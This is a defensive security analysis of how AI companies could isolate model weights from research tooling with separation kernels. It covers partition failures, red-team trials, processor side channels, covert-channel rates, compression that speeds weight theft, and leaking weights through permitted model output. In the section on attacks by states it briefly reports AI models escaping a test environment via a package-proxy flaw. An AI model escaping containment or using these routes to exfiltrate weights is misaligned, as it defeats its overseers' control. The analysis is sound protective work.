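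Thiergart and colleagues accept this and put interpretability and fine-tuning inside the enclave. The research code is tested and signed, but a signature shows only that somebody approved it. A state that had compromised a widely used software library might get its own code through the tests. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could copy data out by combining operations that are individually harmless. They suggest approving whole sequences of operations instead of single ones, but leave open whether this is practical for interpretability.

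Physical separation can still help with jobs that do not need to run at the same time. Rushby describes "periods processing", an old mainframe practice in which one job gets the whole machine and operators wipe it before the next job starts. This suits a data center, where one job may occupy a server for hours or days, and it prevents two jobs from competing for the same cache. But it cannot separate an interpretability program from the weights it analyzes.

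For that kind of work, a separation kernel inside the enclave could put the research code in one partition and the network connection in another, with a guard between them. The research code might be able to read the weights, but it could send data out only through the guard. The two approaches work well together here, because an attacker who defeated the kernel would still need to get terabytes past the hardware cap.

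The enclave would slow researchers down. Someone who now changes an analysis script many times a day would have to wait for testing and signing after each change. A company in a close race with its competitors would be tempted to grant exceptions for urgent projects, much as the designers of early security kernels made exceptions for trusted processes.

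## How partitioned systems have fared under attack

Separate machines slow researchers down, so an AI company would want to know how often software partitions have failed. Green Hills Software says its kernels have never failed. Jaenicke told Aviation Today in 2020 that neither INTEGRITY-178 nor INTEGRITY-178 tuMP had a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.

Green Hills Software has since repeated the claim for narrower pieces of software. *INTEGRITY-178 tuMP Secure Virtualization Technology Garners Platinum Innovators Award* (2025) says that no vulnerability has been reported in that virtualization product's kernel-mode code since 2002. Green Hills Software (2026) makes the same claim for the kernel of its general-purpose INTEGRITY system, covering 28 years.

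### Why a count of zero is weak evidence

A flaw gets a CVE only if somebody finds it and makes it public. Few outsiders can obtain INTEGRITY-178, and a defense customer who found a flaw would probably tell Green Hills privately. The NSA's testers, who attacked the kernel for its certification, had no duty to publish what they learned.

Linux shows how much the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look. TechSpot (2026) reports that developers fixed about 500 CVEs per kernel release for several years and now fix nearly 2,000. The number rose because AI systems made it much easier to search for bugs. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, found that in software whose age was known, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in the summer and fall of 2026 as in 2025. If serious bugs can survive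 that long in Linux, they can also survive in a kernel that few people have examined.

Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code, which implies 10 to 30 bugs in an unverified kernel of 10,000 lines. INTEGRITY-178 probably has fewer, given the testing that DO-178C requires, and many bugs are useless to an attacker, but zero would be surprising.

Keeping the source code secret also protects less than it used to. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview can develop exploits for closed-source software. A state that obtained one device running the kernel could try to do the same.

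The count also excludes hardware flaws. Green Hills Software offers customers mitigations for Spectre and Meltdown, but it calls them processor design flaws, and they do not count against its kernel.

### Flaws in related products

Several products related to the certified kernels have published flaws. The table shows which part failed in each.

| Product | What people found | Part that failed |
|---|---|---|
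| General INTEGRITY, version 5.0.4 | Five flaws, published in March 2019 | Remote-login and web servers |
| VxWorks | Eleven flaws, published in July 2019 | Network stack |
| VxWorks 653, version 2.2 | Four covert channels and a possible fifth | Kernel interface |
| XtratuM, version 3.7.3 | One covert channel and a possible second | Kernel interface |

CVELogic's *ghs integrity_rtos CVE Vulnerabilities* lists five vulnerabilities for INTEGRITY, two of them with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. All five are in add-on software from Interpeak, a networking company, so they do not contradict Green Hills' claim about its kernel. They would still have mattered to anyone who had connected that software's servers to a network. How much an attacker gained would have depended on what the servers' partition could reach.

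Wind River's VxWorks also used a network stack from Interpeak, in which the security company Armis found eleven flaws. Six of them could let a remote attacker run code. Wind River said that VxWorks 653, its partitioned edition for avionics, was not affected.

*Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) traces covert channels to the kernel itself. The paper presents a formal specification that follows ARINC 653. An attempt to prove that this specification leaked nothing failed because the standard itself contained covert channels. For example, the kernel numbers new communication ports from one shared pool, so the number that one partition receives can depend on what another has done. The paper also reports some of the same channels in VxWorks 653 and in two open-source kernels, XtratuM and POK. These channels do not give an attacker control of anything,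 but they carry information between partitions that the policy keeps apart. Ordinary testing would probably have missed them, because every kernel call was doing what the standard required.

There is less public evidence on the other two kernels, LynxSecure and PikeOS. Heiser mentions critical vulnerabilities in the "commercial microkernel-based OSes QNX, INTEGRITY, and Lynx" but does not say which component failed. The five INTEGRITY flaws show that a vulnerability in such a system may lie outside the kernel, so his remark does not establish that Lynx's separation kernel, LynxSecure, has ever failed. For PikeOS, the German evaluators' unsuccessful attacks are still the most useful public evidence.

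### The HACMS trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid a red team of professional penetration testers to attack partitioned vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. The vehicles included a small drone, a ground robot, autonomous trucks and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The red team tried to take over vehicles before and after engineers rebuilt the software.

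Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, shows how the engineers refitted the helicopter's mission computer in stages:

1. The original computer ran everything under one copy of Linux, including the mission manager, the link to the ground station, encryption, GPS and the camera.
2. The engineers moved that whole Linux system into a virtual machine on seL4.
3. They divided its functions between two virtual machines.
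4. They rebuilt everything except the camera software as separate components running directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine.

Before the refit, the red team could take control fairly easily. In 2015 it got six weeks with the refitted helicopter and more access than a real attacker could expect, including access to a partition that ran something nonessential, such as the camera. The team could not break out of that partition to reach the flight controls. During a flight test in February 2017, hostile camera software and a virus introduced during maintenance attacked the mission computer. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its route safely and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

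DARPA later invited visitors at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference to "steal" a drone, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system. Heiser is not a neutral witness, but DARPA ran the event publicly.

HACMS is the most relevant trial for an AI company because the red team started inside a neighboring partition, where an AI company should expect its attacker to be. The before-and-after comparison suggests that the new architecture improved security, although the engineers replaced a lot of other software at the same time.

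But the attackers were trying to seize control of a vehicle, whereas an attacker who wants model weights only has to read them. Leaking a secret through timing doesn't affect how a helicopter flies, so a successful flight doesn't show whether such leaks occurred. Six weeks is also short compared with the several years a level-five operation can take, and the mission computer had no accelerators with direct access to terabytes of memory.

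### The Boeing 787 dispute

In August 2019 Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security company IOActive, told the Black Hat conference about flaws in the Boeing 787's Crew Information System/Maintenance System, a networked unit that supports maintenance work and the crew's electronic documents. Santamarta had found the unit's software on an unprotected Boeing server and analyzed it without access to an aircraft. He argued that an attacker might be able to reach more sensitive networks through the unit, but acknowledged that he could not show whether this would work on a real plane.

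Boeing answered that other barriers stood between the unit and the flight systems. It said IOActive had examined only one part of the 787's network, without access to the larger system. Boeing said its own engineers had tried and failed to exploit the flaws, including on a real 787 set to flight mode. Honeywell, which supplied the unit, agreed that there was no threat to flight safety.

Santamarta examined the code of one unit, while Boeing tested whether an attacker could use flaws in it to reach other systems. Boeing had an interest in the result and did not publish its tests in enough detail for outsiders to check them. The dispute provides almost no evidence about separation kernels, because the unit ran an ordinary version of VxWorks. The 787's central computers use the partitioned VxWorks 653, which Santamarta did not claim to have attacked.

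An AI company could easily end up in the same argument. If a researcher found a serious flaw in a notebook server, the company would say that another barrier protected the weights. It should be able to show outsiders a test of that barrier.

### Flaws that AI systems found in 2026

AI systems can now search large kernels for flaws at a price a minor attacker could pay. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one run in which AI agents found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million in computing charges, or roughly $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. A level-four operation with $10 million could afford eight such runs.

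Developers cannot repair flaws as fast as AI models can find them. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic's model had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects by May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed about 91% of those, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code. An AI company that runs Linux in a partition should assume that an attacker can take over that partition.

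Virtual machines protected against some of these flaws. Bugcrowd describes Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that an AI system found in about an hour and that gives any logged-in user full control. The flaw did not affect Firecracker, AWS's software for running very small virtual machines, because Firecracker's customers do not share the host's kernel.

Two flaws from October 2026 did cross the boundary between a virtual machine and its host:

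- PwnEscape let a virtual machine read its host's memory. Yibelo, in *PwnEscape*, describes how a team using an experimental AI system found it within three days of taking up a $1 million challenge from the cloud company Vercel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the team read memory in Vercel's live service, but took over a host only in the laboratory.
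- Vghost, which an AI system also found, lets some users take control of a Linux machine. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026), in certain setups it also lets a virtual machine take over QEMU, the host program that runs it.

Yibelo stresses that PwnEscape was a flaw in Linux's networking code, not in the hypervisor. A separation kernel leaves networking code out of its trusted part. The research hypervisor SeKVM and AWS's Isolation Engine go further and treat the rest of the host software as hostile, so a flaw like PwnEscape should not let an attacker read another virtual machine's private memory. This conclusion is based on their designs, so an AI company should test it before relying on it.

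Verified code has so far done better than the code around it. Lbath and colleagues write that verified systems have failed mostly at their unverified interfaces, which matches seL4's history. The clean record of seL4's proved code is more convincing than INTEGRITY-178's, because seL4's source code is public and anyone can use an AI system to look for flaws in it.

Formal proof protects a kernel more than small size does, since an AI system can read a small kernel more thoroughly than a large one. Researchers are also using AI to look for flaws in the software around a separation kernel, all of which an AI host depends on. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used AI agents to find flaws in Windows drivers and firmware as well as in the Linux and Apple kernels. *Mjolnir* (2026) applies such agents to root-of-trust firmware, the small program that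 a machine relies on to check its other software.

Real attacks have changed less than the demonstrations suggest. Lbath and colleagues found that attacks did not follow a vulnerability's disclosure any sooner in 2026 than in earlier years. They also reviewed defenses and rated the evidence for dividing software into compartments as moderate. In their example, Google's Chrome browser began isolating websites in separate processes, and reports of bugs that could let one site bypass that isolation then fell from nine to two in six months. But none of the studies they reviewed had tested a defense against an AI attacker.

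### AI agents inside seL4 partitions

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested whether partitions can contain an AI agent that has turned against its user. Each agent and each tool ran in its own partition, and an agent could call only the tools that the configuration allowed. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. On AgentDojo, a standard set of such attacks, limiting the agents' permissions through seL4 cut the attacks' success rate from 48% to 7%. When the attacker controlled the agent's own code, the kernel still blocked 73% of attacks.

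This experiment ran on an emulated processor and did not include attacks on seL4 itself. The results measure how much harm an agent can do with the permissions it has. In Alhindi's example of an accounts office, the agent that approves payments can still approve a false invoice, and the kernel cannot detect that it is false. Research tooling with permission to query a model could misuse that permission in the same way.

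The accounts office needed 22 partitions, half of them for drivers and networking. Its complete policy, a generated list of every kernel object and permission, was 60,207 lines long, too long for any reviewer to read carefully. Alhindi used a program to search the configuration and found dangerous combinations that checking one agent at a time would miss.

### Attacks by states

There is no publicly known case of a top-priority state operation against a certified separation kernel, whether successful or not. The public record would probably look much the same even if such operations had taken place, because both the state that broke into a fighter jet's computer and the state that owned the jet would keep quiet about it.

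States may also have had little reason to attack these kernels directly. In most of the break-ins and serious flaws described above, the weak point was a network service, a device driver or another program next to the isolation mechanism. Alhindi gives another example from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in a package proxy, which fetched software for them and was their only permitted way out. On an AI host, the guard between the weights and the research tooling would be in the same position.

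## Whether partitions hold on shared processors

An attacker who finds no flaw in a kernel or a guard may still find one in the processor. The certificates for INTEGRITY-178B cover chips with a single core, where only one program runs at a time, chosen by the kernel. The processors in AI hosts have dozens or hundreds of cores. Programs on different cores run simultaneously and share caches, memory controllers and the links between them.

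This sharing creates two threats. One program can slow another by competing for memory, which engineers call interference. Aircraft makers worry about this because a flight-control program that finishes late can endanger the aircraft. A program can also learn another's secrets from traces left in shared hardware, and this is the greater danger to model weights.

### Interference between cores

When a core needs data that isn't in its caches, its request joins a queue with requests from other cores. A program can therefore receive all its scheduled processor time and still miss its deadline because its requests are waiting behind those from other cores.

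In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) ran hostile programs on neighboring cores of a popular embedded processor and made a victim program take more than 300 times as long, even though the victim had a core to itself. Dividing the shared cache among the cores did not help, because the cores still shared small buffers inside it. Ordinary programs interfere far less, but an AI company has to plan for hostile ones.

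Aviation authorities set out what they expect in a 2016 position paper, CAST-32A. Europe replaced it with AMC 20-193 in 2022, and the United States followed with AC 20-193 in 2024. The guidance asks the developer to do the following:

- Fix the processor settings that matter and protect them from accidental change.
- Identify the interference channels, which are the features of the hardware or software through which one program could disturb another.
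- Limit the effect of each channel and verify that the limit works.
- Show that the programs together do not need more of any shared resource than the processor can supply.
- Measure each program's worst-case running time with all the other software running. A developer who has shown that the partitioning is robust may test programs separately.

Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178 tuMP limits how much memory bandwidth each core may use. MemGuard, a research system from 2013, enforces such a limit by counting each core's memory requests and giving the core a budget for every millisecond. A core that uses up its budget has to wait for the next millisecond.

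PikeOS can apply one schedule to all cores, so an integrator can reserve a window for a critical program and leave the other cores idle. This removes competition for memory, but on a 192-core server it could leave 191 cores unused during that window.

An AI company could use a list of interference channels as a first draft of its list of covert channels. If one program can slow another, it can send a message by slowing it at some moments and not at others. But the aviation guidance only requires the delay to stay within a limit, so a 5% slowdown that never causes a missed deadline is acceptable on an aircraft even though it can carry a message.

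Verification also lags behind multicore support. In 2017, most of the twenty kernels compared in *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* already supported several cores, but the survey listed multicore verification among the field's main unsolved problems.

### What Meltdown and Spectre broke

To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and runs those instructions early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched along the way may remain in a cache. That data changes how long later accesses to the same part of the cache take, so a program with a precise timer can extract some information about the discarded work.

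Engineers had known for decades that caches could carry signals, but in Rushby's example the attacker needs an accomplice in the secret partition to send them. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, published in January 2018, let an attacker read data from software that was not cooperating.

Meltdown worked because some processors fetched data before they had finished checking whether the program was allowed to read it. When the check failed, the processor discarded the data but left a trace of it. With Spectre, the attacker influences the processor's guesses about what the victim's program will do next. The processor briefly runs the wrong part of that program, which reads secrets the program is allowed to read, and this leaves a trace that the attacker can measure. The discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, reports that Spectre affects almost every system and has been confirmed on Intel,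 AMD and Arm processors.

Every separation kernel had relied on the hardware to ensure that a program learns nothing from memory it may not read, and the proofs made the same assumption. Noninterference proofs treat registers and memory as things a partition can observe, but not the time an instruction takes. Heiser explains that the formal definitions of processor instructions deliberately omit timing, so the seL4 proofs cannot rule out timing leaks. Meltdown and Spectre leaked data through a part of the machine that the theorems did not describe, so the theorems remained true.

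Lynx Software Technologies, the American company behind the LynxSecure separation kernel, announced within weeks that its customers on both Intel and Arm were safe from Meltdown (Lynx, 2018). Lynx's *Design Prevails* explains that most operating systems kept the kernel's memory addresses in the same table as the application's and relied on a permission check to keep the application out. LynxSecure keeps them in separate tables, so a program has no address through which to reach the kernel's memory, even when the processor runs ahead of the permission check. This is a success for the separation-kernel approach. By contrast, seL4's developers had to add a protection against Meltdown to the x86 version of their kernel.

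Separate page tables do not stop Spectre, because the victim is reading its own memory. Embedded Computing Design's *Embedded World 2018* (2018) quotes Lynx as admitting that Spectre is "a greater assurance challenge than Meltdown". According to New Electronics' *Meltdown and Spectre*, Lynx's remedy was to let the integrator run code that handles secrets on processor resources that no untrusted program uses. Where there are too few resources for that, the software needs more careful design.

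### Leaks across virtual machines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept finding similar leaks. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues tested noninterference directly on commercial chips. Their tool ran random programs on either side of a boundary, varied the victim's data and checked whether anything the attacker could measure changed. In 88 machine-days on six Intel and AMD processors, they found four new leaks. The worst was on AMD's Zen 4, where one virtual machine could read any data that another had recently brought into the cache.

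These leaks are among those AMD calls Transient Scheduler Attacks. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) says that fixing them requires both new microcode, the processor's internal firmware, and updates to the operating system and hypervisor.

AMD had said its newer Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two of these attacks. In November 2026 it reversed this and disclosed a third attack in the same group, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). The affected Google Cloud machines include the G4 series, which has NVIDIA accelerators. Google had already added protections between virtual machines, but customers still need a patched operating system to protect programs inside one virtual machine from each other. Neither company reported any use of the attacks against real systems.

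Researchers at ETH Zurich found another leak, VMScape, in September 2025. Their summary in Semiconductor Engineering lists AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel Coffee Lake as affected. A hostile virtual machine could read the memory of its host program, QEMU, at 32 bytes per second on Zen 4. That rate is very slow for copying terabytes of weights, but an attacker who had located a 32-byte decryption key could copy it in a second.

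The Linux kernel documentation adds several other generations of Intel processors to the list. Intel replied in *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing mitigations were enough and that it had worked with Linux developers to apply them. Linux now clears the processor's record of past branches, on which its guesses depend, before returning from a virtual machine to the host program. In one set of network tests by the Linux developer Pawan Gupta, the slowdown was at most 4.3%, and often too small to distinguish from noise.

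Two further groups of flaws matter to an AI host. The first might let a virtual machine take over its host, which is much worse than a slow leak. The Xen Project's *x86* advisory described such a flaw in AMD's older Zen 2 processors in May 2026. The second group defeats the protection that confidential computing gives a virtual machine against its host. *SKYFALL* shows privileged software on an AMD server recovering data from a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* describes another attack from the same week, Mior, which can also alter the virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report. The German research center CISPA found a further weakness, StackWarp, in AMD's encrypted virtual machines on Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors.

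The table gives the published leak rates, including some for boundaries inside a single operating system.

| Result | Boundary crossed | Where researchers measured it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMScape, September 2025 | Virtual machine to host program | AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes per second |
| Interrupt Injection, August 2026 | Program to Linux kernel | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second |
| Spectre on RISC-V, August 2026 | Program to Linux kernel | Xuantie C910 | 338 bytes per second |
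| Cloudflare Workers, August 2026 | One customer's program to another's | Cloudflare's live service | 12 bits per second |

Interrupt Injection worked even with all of Linux's default defenses against one form of Spectre switched on. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that the tested chips were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants, and that software defenses from other processor families do not carry over directly. This matters because seL4's proofs for RISC-V extend to the compiled binary. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another variant that targets software that generates machine code while it runs, including language runtimes, which are common in research tooling.

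The rates are low, and most of the results come from laboratories. Still, an operator should assume that a state knows of unpublished leaks. The defenses are also unreliable. Oleksenko and colleagues point out that some patches turned out to be incomplete or useless, and that researchers routinely disprove vendors' claims about this kind of isolation.

Processor flaws also make a certified kernel harder to maintain, because fixing them often requires changing the kernel or hypervisor. An operator could have to choose between the certified version and the repaired one several times a year.

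### Time protection

Instead of patching each leak as it appears, a kernel could remove the shared traces that all of them depend on. Researchers in the seL4 group call this time protection, by analogy with memory protection. Sison describes three measures:

1. The kernel divides the larger caches outside the core among the partitions. One way to do this is cache coloring. Each page of memory can use only certain parts of the cache, so the kernel gives each partition pages that map to different parts.
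2. When one partition's turn ends, the kernel clears the fast caches, branch predictors and other state inside the core.
3. The kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next partition.

The wait is necessary because the time spent clearing can reveal information about the last partition. Suppose clearing takes 20 to 60 microseconds, depending on how much data that partition changed. The next partition could measure the delay and learn how busy the last one had been. If the kernel always waits until 80 microseconds have passed, the delay is the same every time.

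To choose that length, the designer has to know the longest time a switch can take. Heiser reports that the seL4 group has an analysis of this for open-source 64-bit RISC-V cores. An earlier analysis for Arm went out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take.

Hardware is the main obstacle. The group has implemented time protection on Arm and x86, but commercial processors do not give the kernel a way to clear all of a core's state. Wistoff and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, gave an open-source RISC-V core an instruction for doing this. It slowed programs by only about 2% and needed very little extra circuitry, but the core was a simple one that executes instructions in order. A server core holds much more state, and no maker of AI server processors has announced a similar instruction.

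The proof for seL4 is also unfinished. The group published a formal definition of time protection in 2023 and has been working on a proof for 64-bit RISC-V. The group has to prove, among other things, that the kernel touches only a fixed set of memory addresses while it serves a partition, because any other access could leave a trace in the cache. In July 2026 Sison reported that the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress. The group then has to extend it to the C code and to partitions that communicate.

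A one-way channel between partitions can still leak data in the reverse direction. Suppose the research tooling writes prompts to a shared page of memory that the weight-handling partition may only read. Each read can change what is in the cache, so the tooling can time its own next access to the page and detect whether the other partition has read it. A compromised program in the weight-handling partition could then send data out by choosing whether to read the page.

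The seL4 group tried several software remedies. Copying each message between separate pages is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared pages wastes space. A third method, loading other data to push out the old contents, still leaked. The group is now using an experimental RISC-V system whose hardware can clear one partition's share of the cache at a time.

Even once completed, time protection would work better for partitions that take turns on a core than for partitions that run simultaneously on different cores, which would still compete for memory bandwidth. A kernel can avoid this by switching all the cores to the same partition at once, but then the weight-handling code and the research tooling can never run at the same time.

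### Giving each partition its own cores

The simplest remedy available today is to stop partitions from sharing a core. Branch predictors, fast caches and most of the internal buffers involved in these leaks belong to a single core, and several of the attacks above need the attacker and the victim to use the same one. Many processors run two programs at once on each core, so a partition must have the whole core to itself. Linux can warn administrators when this sharing leaves a gap in its defense against VMScape, according to its kernel documentation.

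*Quarantine* (2023) tested this idea on Linux and its hypervisor, KVM. It ran virtual machines on separate cores from each other and from the privileged software that serves them. This stopped 24 of the 27 known attacks of this type on Intel processors. On a standard set of small operating-system tests, the average overhead was 11.2%, less than with the usual separate patches. The approach should also stop many undiscovered attacks, because it does not depend on knowing which structure inside the core leaks.

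Dedicated cores are practical on a large server. Reserving 16 of 192 cores for weight-handling code takes about 8% of the processor, and AWS already gives most of its virtual machines their own cores. But data can still leak between cores. CrossTalk, an attack on Intel processors published in 2020, read data from another core through a buffer shared by the whole chip.

Giving each partition a whole processor isolates it more strongly than giving it a group of cores. Many AI servers have two processors, each with its own caches, memory controllers and memory. The table shows what partitions would still share under each arrangement.

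| Each partition has | What it no longer shares | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cores | Fast caches, branch predictors, most internal buffers | Last-level cache, memory controllers, memory chips, links inside the processor, power and heat |
| Its own cores and a fixed part of the last-level cache | Also space in that cache | Small buffers inside the cache, and everything else in the row above |
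| Its own processor and the memory attached to it | Also the last-level cache, memory controllers and memory chips | The link between processors, power supply, cooling, management controller |

Sharing memory chips also exposes partitions to an attack known as Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. Dedicated cores do not prevent this, and a flipped bit in the kernel's tables could give an attacker access to another partition. Keeping each partition in its own processor's memory physically prevents hostile code from reaching those rows.

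Bandwidth limits can reduce competition for the parts that remain shared. Some server processors now enforce these limits in hardware, but only approximately. This is enough to stop one program from starving another, though small variations can still carry a signal.

An AI company could therefore run the research tooling on one processor of a two-processor server and the weight-handling code on the other. The kernel would have to prevent each side from using the other's memory, except for the buffers that lead to the guard. This would close most of the published leaks without new chips. It does not suit every server. Designers usually connect half of the accelerators to each processor, so the weight-handling code would have to reach half of them through the processor that runs the hostile tooling.

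## Whether covert channels could carry out model weights

Research tooling that runs on its own processor still shares a power supply, cooling and the link between processors with the code that handles the weights. Any of these could become a covert channel, a path that carries information through something not meant for communication. No kernel closes every such channel, so an AI company has to decide how fast a leak it can tolerate. Most known covert channels would take centuries to carry a frontier model's weights, but they could carry a decryption key in seconds.

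### How evaluators find and measure a channel

*Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for an early time-sharing system, describes a classic covert channel. A program with access to secrets sends a 1 by using up the last free record on a shared disk, or a 0 by leaving it free. A program without access reads the bit by checking whether the disk is full. Neither program opens a file it is not allowed to read, so access rules do not stop them.

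Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, covers several ways to search for such channels. In one of them, the shared resource matrix, evaluators list everything that two partitions share and ask which items one partition can alter and the other can observe. Here is an invented extract for an AI host:

| Resource | Can the weight-handling partition alter it? | Can the research tooling observe it? | Possible channel? |
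|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool of free memory | Yes | Yes, when a request fails | Yes |
| Shared cache | Yes | Yes, by timing its own accesses | Yes |
| Kernel version number | No | Yes | No |
| Weight-handling partition's private memory | Yes | No | No |

The evaluators then check whether each possible channel works in practice and estimate its capacity. Suppose the two programs can fill and test the memory pool once every 10 milliseconds. If every bit arrives correctly, the channel carries 100 bits per second. Other programs also use the pool, so some bits arrive wrong. If a fraction e of them flip at random, the capacity per round is:

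```
1 − h(e),  where  h(e) = −e·log₂(e) − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)
```

With 11% of bits wrong, the channel carries half a bit per round, or 50 bits per second, because the sender has to add redundancy so that the receiver can correct the errors.

Designers can remove a channel, slow it or log its use. Gligor explains that the memory channel disappears if the designer fixes the allocation in advance or gives each security level its own pool. Separation kernels with fixed memory quotas already do this. Where removal is impractical, designers can add delays or noise to lower the channel's capacity. Logging can alert the operator that the channel is being used, but does not block it.

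### The rates that evaluators accepted

The best-known thresholds for covert channels come from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book. It rates a channel's bandwidth as high above 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers a maximum below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also says that removing every channel between those two rates might slow a system too much.

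Those figures make sense for documents. At 100 bits per second, a 3,000-character page leaks in four minutes, and at 1 bit per second it takes nearly seven hours.

In the SKPP, the Information Assurance Directorate required a kernel to limit the capacity of covert channels between partitions, but left the maximum blank for the vendor to fill in. Green Hills Software (2010) gave no number in its security target for INTEGRITY-178B. It wrote instead that the maximum depends on how the system's architect configures scheduling and caching and controls timing variations and exceptions.

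That fairly describes where the leaks come from. But the covert-channel requirement that NSA evaluators had to check set no numeric limit, which made it hard for a kernel to fail. An AI company could not learn from this document how fast its partitions might leak, so it would have to measure its own configuration.

### How long the weights would take to leak

A model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 8 × 10¹² bits of weights, or one terabyte. The table shows how long it would take to leak either those weights or a 256-bit decryption key at various rates.

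Vendors publish few measurements for separation kernels, so the measured rates come from other systems. Those for physical channels are from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

| Channel or threshold | Bits per second | Time for the weights | Time for the key |
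|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, usually acceptable below this | 1 | 250,000 years | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| Cloudflare Workers, August 2026 | 12 | 21,000 years | 21 seconds |
| Magnetic field from a processor, through a metal cage | 40 | 6,300 years | 6 seconds |
| Interrupt Injection, August 2026 | 44 | 5,800 years | 6 seconds |
| Orange Book, high above this | 100 | 2,500 years | 3 seconds |
| VMScape, September 2025 | 256 | 990 years | 1 second |
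| Processor's power use, read from the power line | 1,000 | 250 years | 0.3 seconds |
| Spectre on RISC-V, August 2026 | 2,704 | 94 years | 0.1 seconds |
| Radio emissions from memory chips at close range, 2020 | 300,000 | 309 days | 1 millisecond |
| A link of 1 megabit per second | 1,000,000 | 93 days | Under 1 millisecond |
| A link of 1 gigabit per second | 1,000,000,000 | 2.2 hours | Under 1 microsecond |

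None of the processor leaks could carry the whole model out of one machine within a useful time. But those attacks took data from software that was not designed to leak it. A hostile program inside the partition that handles the weights could send data deliberately, and probably faster. The radio channel is fast enough to matter, but the attacker needs a receiver within a few meters.

### Keys, fleets and compression

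Even at 1 bit per second, the bottom of the Orange Book's range, an attacker who already has the encrypted weight files could get the key in under five minutes. Changing the key afterwards does not help, because the old key still decrypts the stolen copy.

Leaks from many machines also add up. Ten thousand servers leaking 100 bits per second each have a combined rate of 1 megabit per second, which reduces the transfer time from 2,500 years to 93 days. The attacker has to give each server a different piece of the weights and then collect the pieces. If research tooling runs on every server and reports to one job scheduler, the attacker may already have a way to collect them.

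A thief may also be able to make the weights much smaller before sending them out. Companies compress models only as far as they can still run them efficiently, but a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced small groups of weights with entries from a shared codebook, then compressed the remaining error in the same way. They restored the model by rebuilding approximate weights and training it further.

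A model of 1.5 billion parameters was compressed from 16 bits per parameter to about one, and it lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam. The process included extra training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the compressed file had preserved the model's knowledge.

At one bit per parameter, the trillion-parameter model shrinks eightfold, and sending it at 1 megabit per second takes 12 days instead of 93. Brown and colleagues also found signs that larger models compress further. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the error in the weights stayed low even at 0.1 bits per parameter. They did not restore that model and test it, so this is a much weaker result. If the same compression worked on the trillion-parameter model, the theft would take 28 hours.

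Shorter thefts are also harder to catch. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ over T days. If p is 1%, a 93-day theft succeeds 39% of the time and a 12-day theft 89%. They also tested defenses and preferred watermarks hidden in the weights, which are inexpensive and fairly robust. Watermarks help investigators trace a stolen model but do not prevent the theft.

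### The output that the policy permits

A compromised inference engine could send out the weights in its answers, which the policy already permits, without using a covert channel. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens per second from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token can carry up to log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, so the server's permitted output can carry up to 166 kilobits per second, more than 1,600 times the Orange Book's upper threshold. At that rate, one server could send the full weights in about 18 months, or in ten weeks after eightfold compression.

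Gligor left out covert channels that only trusted administrators could use, because administrators had more effective ways to disclose secrets. The same reasoning applies to the inference engine, since an attacker who controls it has little reason to signal through a cache at a few hundred bits per second.

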